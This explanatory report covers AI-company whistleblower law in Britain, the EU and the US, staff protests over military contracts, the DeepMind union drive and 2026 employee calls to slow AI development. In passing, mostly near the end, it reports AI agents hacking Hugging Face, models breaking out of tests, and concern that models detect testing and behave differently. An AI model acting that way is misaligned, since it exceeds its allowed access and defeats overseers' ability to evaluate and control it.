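British law already protects workers who report many dangers that break no law. To be protected under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Another is that someone has broken a legal obligation or is likely to, even if the obligation comes from foreign law. A tester in London can therefore be protected for reporting a breach of the EU's AI Act or of SB 53, although Britain has no frontier AI law.

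The word "likely" could cause difficulty for people who worry about small chances of catastrophe. In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2004 case about a breach of legal duties, a British appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic falls far short of that. The worker can argue that exposing people to a serious risk endangers them, even if they will probably escape harm. This is a sensible reading of "endangered", but a tribunal might not accept it.

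The law protects workers who report a danger to their employer, on conditions that are fairly easy to meet. It also protects workers who report to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on a government list, if they believe the information is substantially true and falls within that body's responsibilities. No body on the list specialises in frontier AI. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to the public from work activities, which arguably include building a model that could help make a weapon, but it was set up to inspect factories and building sites.

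The law can also protect a worker who goes to the press. The worker must believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. Unless the problem is exceptionally serious, they also need a further reason, such as having already told the employer or reasonably fearing retaliation.

In Britain, section 43J of the same Act voids contract terms that stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A DeepMind employee who reported a skipped test to a suitable recipient could therefore rely on it against the company's lifelong ban on criticism. The worker has to disclose information, so an employee who says that managers stopped a particular test would probably be protected, but one who says only that Google builds AI recklessly may not be.

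### The shortened test, reported outside the company

In the earlier invented example, an evaluator at OpenAI found that a team had stopped a biological weapons test after 100 of 400 planned attempts, and that the launch summary left this out. Nobody has acted, and the launch is now days away. Suppose the evaluator could work in San Francisco, Dublin or London.

California's law covers the evaluator because the evaluator assesses catastrophic risks, and it protects reports to the attorney general. If OpenAI's safety framework required the full test, the evaluator can report a violation. OpenAI might answer that the framework lets the company's experts decide how many attempts to make.

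The legal ground for reporting a danger is weaker, because the evaluator knows that the evidence is thin but doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. If OpenAI publishes the misleading summary at launch, the evaluator can also report it as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The evaluator's legal position may therefore improve at launch, when the warning is much less useful.

If Grassley's bill became law, the evaluator could call the refusal to finish the test an inappropriate response to a danger. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was in the case of Teresa Chambers, who was dismissed as chief of the US Park Police after warning that it had too few officers. A biological attack would be very serious, but the evaluator has little evidence of how likely or imminent one is. Before the launch, a member of Congress could ask OpenAI about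 the missing attempts, which might achieve more than a formal complaint.

If the evaluator worked in Dublin, they could tell the AI Office that OpenAI had not done the proper testing that the AI Act requires. They wouldn't need to show that the model had failed. The office can demand documents and test the model itself, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but each of these steps may take longer than a few days. Under Irish law, the evaluator could also argue separately that people's safety is at risk.

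If the evaluator worked in London, they could claim legal protection on the grounds of the danger to health and safety, the possible breach of the AI Act, or the concealment of either. Because they had already told a manager, the law might also protect them if they went to a newspaper, provided a tribunal considered that reasonable. Their case would be stronger if they left out the prompts and the model's answers, since publishing instructions for making a weapon would be hard to defend.

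| | California, SB 53 | Proposed federal Act | EU directive | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's best ground | Breach of the published framework | Poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Inadequate testing under the AI Act | Danger to health or safety, or breach of a legal duty |
| Best outside recipient | State attorney general | Regulator or member of Congress | AI Office | A prescribed person |
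| Press | No | No | If authorities fail to act, or if the danger is imminent | If reasonable and further conditions hold |
| Independent contractors | No | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Main weakness | Depends on the framework's wording | Not law | Reports may take months | No specialist regulator |

London offers the evaluator the widest choice of recipients for a report, and Dublin has the best-equipped recipient. California's law is the most specific about AI, but the attorney general can use SB 53 itself only to seek a penalty, not to stop the launch. In all these places, a lawyer should check the facts before the evaluator reports, because the evaluator can lose protection by reporting to the wrong recipient, even if the report is true.

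### Proving retaliation

The evaluator may still lose a case after reporting to the right recipient. Suppose OpenAI dismisses the evaluator six weeks after the report for sharing confidential files with a colleague. The evaluator has to link the dismissal to the report, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence of its reasons.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit. The employee must show that retaliation for the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Grassley's bill borrows a similar test from aviation law, as does Sarbanes-Oxley.

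Suppose a court finds a 60% chance that the report contributed to the dismissal, and a 65% chance that OpenAI would have dismissed the evaluator over the files anyway. Suppose also that clear and convincing evidence means a probability of about 75%. The evaluator wins, because 60% is more than the 50% the evaluator has to exceed and 65% is less than the 75% OpenAI has to reach. OpenAI would have won if it had only needed to show that its explanation was more likely than not.

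European rules go further. Once an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise. British tribunals apply a stricter test to dismissals. The report must be the only or main reason for the dismissal, so an employee can lose even if the report played a part. For lesser punishments, such as a denied promotion, the report only needs to have had a material influence on the decision.

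Companies can also admit that a report led to the dismissal but blame how the employee made it. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), a bank dismissed its head of financial audit after she raised a legitimate concern and, in the bank's view, insulted a colleague's professional integrity while doing so. The Court of Appeal accepted that the bank dismissed her for her conduct, not for her concern. This distinction is fair to employers, since someone who reports a danger should not be free to bully colleagues. But it can leave employees unprotected, because accusing a colleague of endangering the public usually causes offence.

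OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how these rules could apply. Tomek Korbak's warnings to managers about monitoring could count as protected disclosures under SB 53 if he had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk. His conversations with METR could not, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. SB 53 might therefore help him if his warnings were part of the reason for his dismissal, but not if OpenAI dismissed him only for those conversations. Only OpenAI's internal messages could show why it dismissed him, and an employee usually has to sue before seeing them.

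When raising concerns is part of an employee's job, being punished soon after raising one is weak evidence of retaliation. A court would learn more from whether managers had complained about the employee before the warning, and from how the company treated others who broke the same rule. An employee who expects retaliation should keep copies of past performance reviews, where company rules allow it, and raise the concern in writing so that nobody can later deny receiving it.

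Even a strong case can remain unresolved for more than a decade. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012, after he complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his reports. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and won before a jury in 2017. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that he did not have to prove that UBS had meant to retaliate. In 2025 a lower court found a fault in the jury instructions and ordered a new trial.

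## What has staff opposition to military work achieved?

Employees of AI companies have organised against military contracts since 2018. They won one clear victory that year, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract and promised not to build weapons. Google dropped the promise in 2025, and in 2026 it signed a much broader Pentagon deal although hundreds of its staff had asked it not to. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are now trying to unionise, which would give them a legal right to negotiate, though perhaps not about military work.

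### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Under Project Maven, Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract in 2018 and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building technology for war. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. This was a fairly easy concession, because Google did not have to break an agreement.

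Days later, Google published its AI principles, in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The petitioners got less than they had asked for, but employees now had a written rule to cite. In October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying the work might conflict with its principles. It also admitted that it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may have had little chance of winning.

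The protest changed what Google was willing to do for nearly seven years, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from getting the technology. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and the US has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and a Google colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. The promises were easier to remove than a term in a union contract would have been, because Google's executives had written the principles themselves and needed nobody else's consent to change them.

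### The Nimbus dismissals

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins against it at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards. HR NEWS reports that No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protests, puts the total at about 50, a number Google did not confirm. Google said everyone it dismissed had disrupted work inside its buildings, but some of those dismissed said many of them had not entered the offices.

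Google kept the contract, which would have been harder to leave than Maven. In December 2020, before Google bid, one of its lawyers warned that winning would mean accepting non-negotiable terms that favoured Israel's government.

The protesters also had little evidence of what the Israeli military did with Google's services. A draft contract obtained by TIME showed that Google had billed Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting, but TIME found no evidence that the military used Google's cloud to choose targets. Unlike safety testers, who can see how a model behaves, engineers whose company sells computing power to an army usually can't see how the army uses it.

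The following month, 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. They had some reason to expect sympathy, since DeepMind had signed a pledge in 2018 not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* described the letter as a sign of debate rather than a major action, and predicted it would change little. Nine months after the letter, Google dropped its own weapons pledge.

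### The letters of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models without special restrictions. In the joint letter that Lovely describes, Google and OpenAI staff opposed the same two uses that Anthropic's leaders were refusing to allow. The signatories were in effect asking their own leaders to follow a competitor, but neither company did.

In April, over 600 Google employees, including around 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, signed another letter asking Google to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not otherwise be sure of avoiding harmful uses. The demand was much broader than the earlier letter's, but it addressed a real problem, because few of Google's staff could check what the Pentagon did in secret. Google went on to sign a classified deal despite the letter.

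OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) describes the contract as allowing any lawful government purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Google told the New York Times that it remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Even if a company sincerely holds that view, it may have no power to enforce it against a customer.

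Alex Turner, whose proposal for stricter terms had stalled among Google's policy staff, gives a fuller account in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He first campaigned against Google's cloud sales to Department of Homeland Security agencies, after the department's officers killed two people in January. On 9 February he spoke to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly criticised the killings. Dean suggested that he email the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud.

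Turner thought losing Dean would be a disaster for Google, and wondered why someone with so much leverage had not already ended those contracts. He concluded that a chief scientist cannot keep getting his way by threatening to quit. Even the employees a company most needs have to save that threat for a few decisions, and Dean may have cared more about other issues.

Turner resigned over the Pentagon deal. According to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android phone security, also resigned over the deal and wrote to colleagues that the company's management had lost its moral compass.

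| Episode | Demand | Participants | Tactic | Company response | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | End the contract; never build technology for war | About 4,000 | Petition, resignations | Google let the contract lapse and published its AI principles | Weapons pledge until 2025; Pentagon used other suppliers |
| Nimbus, 2024 | End work for Israel's government | 28 to about 50 dismissed | Sit-ins | Google dismissed protesters | Contract continued |
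| Removal of the pledge, 2025 | Restore it | DeepMind staff in London | Union organising | Google refused voluntary recognition | Undecided |
| Letter of early 2026 | No domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight | Nearly 1,000 at Google, over 100 at OpenAI | Joint letter | Both later accepted "any lawful use" | No known contract limits |
| Letter of April 2026 | No classified work | Over 600 at Google | Letter, then resignations | Google signed the deal | Deal stands; union drive grew |

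### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, the grid researcher who broke her non-disparagement clause, joined DeepMind in 2023. She learned about Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters. She says there was no movement in London at the time and she didn't know what else to do, so she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office. While on maternity leave she considered not going back, but a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons introduced her to people organising a union.

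She stayed for another year to help them. In February 2026 she co-organised a demonstration outside the office, and after Google announced the Pentagon deal she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She resigned in October. Her job had no connection to weapons, but she told Democracy Now! that she could not in good faith keep promoting AI as a benefit to humanity while Google was "complicit in a genocide". Israel strongly rejects the accusation of genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians.

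Liguori blames people's current decisions, such as deploying AI in armies without limits, and thinks attention to rogue AI lets executives avoid responsibility for them. She told The Intercept that her colleagues disagreed about military work. They broadly opposed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, she said, but many accepted that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. The April letter's ban on all classified work may therefore have asked for more than most DeepMind staff wanted.

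Publicity about her contract helped win a concession on the contract's lifelong ban on criticism, but Google kept its military contracts. Looking back, she thought petitions had been too weak: "We should have gone on strike this year."

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge. Its organisers work with two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Both had already been campaigning across Google's British offices about layoffs, pay and grievance procedures, as Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes. The DeepMind organisers want Google to

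- end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military,
- restore its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools,
- create an independent ethics body, and
- let individuals refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

In early May 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the unions as representatives of its staff. The unions asked Google in a letter to grant this voluntarily. According to Fortune (2026), the company replied that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both accounts are accurate, because union members had voted to seek recognition but DeepMind's other employees had not voted. The unions did not publish the number of voters, so the 98% is almost no evidence of what DeepMind staff as a whole think.

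On 19 May, Google refused to recognise the unions but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. The unions had good reason to accept, since British law bars a union from applying for compulsory recognition if it turns down such an offer made in time. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU welcomed the discussions and predicted a ballot within months.

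The talks failed. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a WIRED report, gives both sides' accounts. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who opposed one. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes.

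The vote had not yet taken place when Steinhorn wrote about it on 1 December. Steinhorn puts the number of eligible staff at 1,200, while WIRED estimated about 1,000. The organisers hope that more than half will vote. They have avoided having a single leader, an idea they took partly from Serbia's student protest movement.

Employees who oppose military work have reason to be cautious. A DeepMind engineer who handed out leaflets about Israel and urged colleagues to unionise claims that Google unfairly dismissed him. Google disputes his account and says he resigned, according to BHRRC's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*.

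In November 2026, UK staff at the video game company Rockstar voted 75.3% to 24.7% against union recognition, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. Rockstar's staff voted within days of the launch of an extremely successful game, and DeepMind's staff have different grievances, but the result shows that a union's active supporters can hold very different views from the rest of the workforce.

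### How a British union wins recognition

The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* explains the procedure for applications received since 30 October 2026, when the rules took effect. The unions applied 13 days later.

1. **Request.** The union asks the employer in writing to recognise it for a defined group of workers, the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to reply.
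2. **Talks.** If the employer refuses but offers to negotiate, they have another 20 working days, which they can extend. If they still don't agree, the union can apply to the committee.
3. **Acceptance.** The committee appoints a panel of three, which normally has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the bargaining unit must belong to the union. For 1,000 DeepMind staff, that means 100 members.
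4. **Bargaining unit.** If the two sides can't agree on which workers to include, the panel decides. It gives priority to a group compatible with effective management. An employer can benefit from a wider group if the union has less support there.
5. **Access.** The union can ask to meet the workers and can pay an independent person to send them its material. Neither side may threaten or bribe anyone to influence the outcome.
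6. **Ballot.** If most of the workers are already union members, the panel normally grants recognition without a ballot. Otherwise an independent body holds a secret vote, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
7. **Bargaining.** The two sides agree on how to negotiate, or the committee sets a procedure that a court can enforce.

The new rules help the DeepMind organisers. Previously a union also had to persuade the committee that most workers were likely to favour recognition, and then win the support of at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit in a ballot, which meant at least 400 votes in a unit of 1,000. Now it needs only a majority of the votes cast, so if 300 of those workers voted, 151 votes would be enough. A union that won with 151 votes would have the same legal rights as one that won with more, but would struggle to make a convincing strike threat, which may be why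 the organisers want a high turnout.

If Google disputes the bargaining unit and each main stage takes its full standard time, the ballot would take place around late February 2027. The panel can extend most deadlines. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records an earlier case in which the CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025 and lost more than a year later. A defeat at DeepMind would prevent the same unions, for three years, from applying again for substantially the same staff.

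Another union, Prospect, has also gained access to Google's British offices to recruit staff, under a new legal right (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). If Prospect signed up 10% of the same workers and made a competing application before the panel accepted either, the panel would have to reject both. Nothing suggests that Prospect plans to do this.

### Can the union bargain about military work?

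Google argues that a recognised union could bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and not over which contracts the company accepts. Google is right that the law requires bargaining only on those three subjects, but the statutory right also covers "any other matters agreed by the parties", so Google could agree to discuss military work or refuse. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions themselves asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays.

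Recognition could still help indirectly. A union with several hundred members could ask Google to discuss the right to refuse in return for an agreement on pay. It could also organise a strike. A British union can do this without recognition, but it must first hold a separate ballot of its members.

British law protects a union from most lawsuits over a strike only if the strike is part of a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about employment matters such as working conditions or how managers assign work. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting a football final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the staff had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. A later judge in the House of Lords doubted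 that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute so easily.

For DeepMind staff, the demand for a right to refuse is a better basis for a strike than the demand that Google stop selling to Israel, because a right to refuse would change their terms of work, while sales to Israel concern Google's choice of customers.

Staff have also discussed a research strike, in which they would stop only the work that would significantly improve a core product. One DeepMind employee told The National that this could mean halting improvements to Gemini, Google's main AI model (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). Google would lose ground to competitors, but existing users would keep their service, so the strike would do little harm to schools or hospitals that rely on it.

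A research strike would be hard to run. Participants would have to agree on what counts as a significant improvement, and nobody could easily tell a striking researcher from one whose experiments had failed. British employers can also refuse partial work and withhold all of an employee's pay, though wealthy researchers could afford to go unpaid for a while. No research strike had taken place by early December 2026, and Liguori told Steinhorn that she was not saying one was close.

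### Collective action under American law

American organisers face a harder task because of the long delays and weak penalties that Andrias describes. In Britain, the committee works to deadlines and can declare a union recognised if an employer defies its orders. American workers also normally need signatures from 30% of the proposed group to get an election, compared with the British requirement of 10% membership.

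American employers have to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, a wider list than the British one, but they generally do not have to bargain over their choice of products or customers. Most American AI staff would therefore face the same objection that Google is making in London.

American law protects employees who act together without a union, if they do so for "mutual aid or protection". The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that this can include political advocacy when it relates to their interests as employees. Staff who object to being made to build weapons could perhaps meet that test, but it would be harder for those who object to a foreign army's use of a product they never worked on.

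American law generally doesn't protect people who occupy an employer's property or who refuse only part of their work while staying on the payroll, so a research strike would be riskier in San Francisco than a complete walkout. The law also excludes supervisors and managers, probably including most of the senior people who signed the April letter. The dismissed Nimbus protesters complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces these rules, but no outcome has become public.

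### Why did staff succeed in 2018 and fail in 2026?

Maven was a small contract. Managers told staff it was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that they expected such work to grow to $250 million a year. Google has not published the value of its 2026 deal, but its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, well under 0.1% of the annual revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. The direct income therefore can't explain much, but the Pentagon and its allies may spend far more on AI in future, and a company that refuses now may lose those sales too.

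Donald Trump was president in both 2018 and 2026, so his presence alone explains little of the difference. But in 2018 the government let Google leave Maven without obvious punishment, while in 2026 it threatened Anthropic with what Turner calls economic destruction. That threat probably made Google's executives more willing to sign. Google had already become less tolerant of protest by 2024, though, when it dismissed the Nimbus protesters under President Biden.

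Competitors also mattered more than in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft wanted Pentagon work then, but by 2026 Google's closest competitors in frontier AI were signing similar deals. Google defended its deal by saying it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of suppliers. When many companies sign, each attracts less blame, and a company that refuses is easier to single out. Anthropic nevertheless refused, and its stock market listing still succeeded, although Google could not have known in April how well Anthropic would do.

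Google's mass layoffs in 2023 probably made ordinary engineers more afraid for their jobs, while leading AI researchers had become even more valuable since 2018. If scarcity of talent alone decided these disputes, DeepMind's researchers should have done better than the Maven protesters. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the dispute over defence contracts, along with delayed models and departures, had unsettled DeepMind, but Google kept the Pentagon deal.

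Google may have been more determined in 2026, but citing only its refusal to give in as evidence would make that explanation circular. Its earlier actions provide some separate evidence. Before the 2026 letters, Google had accepted Nimbus on terms that gave it little control, fired people who protested, and removed the pledge that staff could have cited against the Pentagon deal.

Participation also fell. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition were nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees, while the 600 who signed in April 2026 were about 0.3% of roughly 190,000. Google's tougher approach, including the Nimbus dismissals, may have kept some employees from signing. Others probably agreed with the deal.

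Government pressure, Google's tougher approach and lower participation explain the difference better than the size of the contract or the scarcity of researchers. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which of the three mattered most. Staff in 2026 wrote letters, demonstrated and resigned one at a time, but they never stopped work together, the tactic that would have hurt Google most.

### Should elected governments decide?

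Many people think that staff should lose these disputes. The objection that nobody elected AI employees is stronger in defence, because voters choose a government partly to defend them, and courts and legislatures can restrain that government. Soldiers could die for lack of better equipment, and an authoritarian rival would not let its engineers refuse. Better analysis of drone footage might also save civilians, if it helps an army identify them.

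This is a strong argument against letting staff decide what an army may buy, but a weaker argument that a particular company has to sell, since democracies normally let businesses decline government work. Relying on what is "lawful" also assumes that the law is up to date. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could analyse millions of people's messages cheaply, and officials often interpret that law in secret. The argument from democracy gives staff in London little reason to defer to the American or Israeli government, because most of them can't vote for either.

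Letting individual employees refuse military work interferes less with an elected government's decision than letting staff veto the contract, because the company can still accept the contract and assign willing people to it. The exception is when nearly everyone with an essential skill refuses.

It is hard to decide what counts as taking part in military work. British doctors and nurses have a legal right not to participate in abortions, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that this right covered hands-on treatment but not supervising the staff who provide it. A similar right would let an engineer refuse to adapt Gemini for a targeting system. But people who improve Gemini's general reasoning help every customer, including the Pentagon, and a right broad enough to cover them would let them refuse most of their job.

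## What have employees' calls for slower development achieved?

In 2026, many employees asked for a way to slow the development of AI itself, a broader demand than opposing a military contract because it would affect every product rather than one customer. Company leaders publicly agreed with much of what they said, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work. But these pauses followed security incidents more closely than anything employees did, so it is hard to show that employees caused them.

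### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow them all down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

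The campaign asks for preparations for a slowdown, not for one to begin. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it.

The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list, shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere, including Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The signatories included a recruiter, an account executive and a consultant as well as researchers and engineers, and 267 people signed anonymously. The total had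 reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison.

Most staff did not sign the open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes estimates by Andrew Trask, who divided early signature counts by each company's employee count on LinkedIn. He estimated that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The OpenAI figure is probably too low, because LinkedIn listed over 10,000 employees there, while the Financial Times reported 4,500 in March. With 4,500 employees, the share would be nearly 8%.

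Many senior people signed the letter, including Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI was more cautious, saying only that AI development may "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

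### Pressure on management or support for it?

Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The signatories asked the government to act but asked nothing of their own companies. In the short term, then, they were mostly supporting management. An executive who wants regulation can now tell politicians that more than a thousand people in the industry want it too.

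The letter could still put some pressure on management later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it would establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Someone who may keep quiet for fear of being alone in worrying finds it easier to speak after seeing hundreds of colleagues' names. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. If executives who signed later claim that slowing down is unthinkable, staff can quote them.

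Almost a quarter of the signatories at launch withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have worried about online abuse or future employers.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He compared them to engineers who think a bridge may well collapse but begin by praising the commutes it could provide. thezvi would also have liked blunter language, but argues that a stronger letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. He is probably right, so we can infer less from the number of signatures. The letters against Pentagon contracts attracted fewer people and failed, but they were a better test of staff power because their signatories asked companies to give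 up something company leaders wanted.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter in July, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon gave different reasons for distrusting the two companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

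According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone to build such powerful systems. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also worried that models can now detect when they are being tested, since they may then behave differently in real use.

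Coxon was therefore making a forecast rather than reporting a particular wrong. He mainly showed how seriously he took the danger. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026), though many people who saw it may have scrolled past. The Fortune reporter complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did, however, urge researchers at AI companies to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions".

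Several employees did speak up. Besides estimating the chance of extinction, Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern among employees rose with seniority and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also voiced their fears that week.

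Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter, so Coxon did not change their minds, but his resignation seems to have encouraged them to say more, and more bluntly. Hubinger's and Marks's statements are more useful to outsiders than the letter, because both men described weaknesses in work they lead. Regulators could ask Anthropic whether it now has a plan and who has reviewed it.

### Organising and testifying

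In the days after the resignation, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss how to organise, according to The Irish Times. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. That they had signed so many suggests they were concerned, but also that each letter had changed little.

On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". This plan is more ambitious than the July letter, because employees would use their leverage on their own employers. To succeed, the Coalition would have to decide which commitments matter most, learn when a company breaks one, and have enough members willing to respond together.

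As of early December 2026, no campaign, demand or agreement by the Coalition appears to be public, so there is no evidence yet that it has changed a company's decision. It may be working privately, and its members would have reason to be discreet after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

In October, current and former staff of AI companies testified to the New York City Council about the risks of AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) also noted that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy. A city council has little authority over how a company in California trains its models, so the hearing was more likely to inform the public and other lawmakers than to directly change the companies' conduct.

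Members of Congress had already responded to the warnings in September. Senators Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for investigations. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called the warnings a "wake-up call" and wanted Congress to create an agency to regulate AI. But later that month Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills.

The Trump administration, the main addressee of the July letter, has taken some steps. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. The force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked an official to set up an incident-reporting system. This would help the government notice a problem, but would not give it the tools to slow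 development that the signatories requested.

### Did staff make the companies slow down?

The table sets employees' actions beside the other events that could explain what the companies did.

| 2026 | Employees | Companies | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | | Anthropic calls for a coordinated way to pause | US government forces two Anthropic models offline |
| July | More than 1,100 sign the letter | OpenAI pauses training; both companies pause some tests | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face; Anthropic's models also break out of tests |
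| August | | OpenAI starts training a model more powerful than Astra | |
| 1–7 September | | OpenAI's chief scientist favours slowing down | State lawmakers warn about the incidents |
| 8–12 September | Coxon resigns; serving staff support him | Amodei calls for slower progress; Altman agrees | Both companies are preparing to list their shares |
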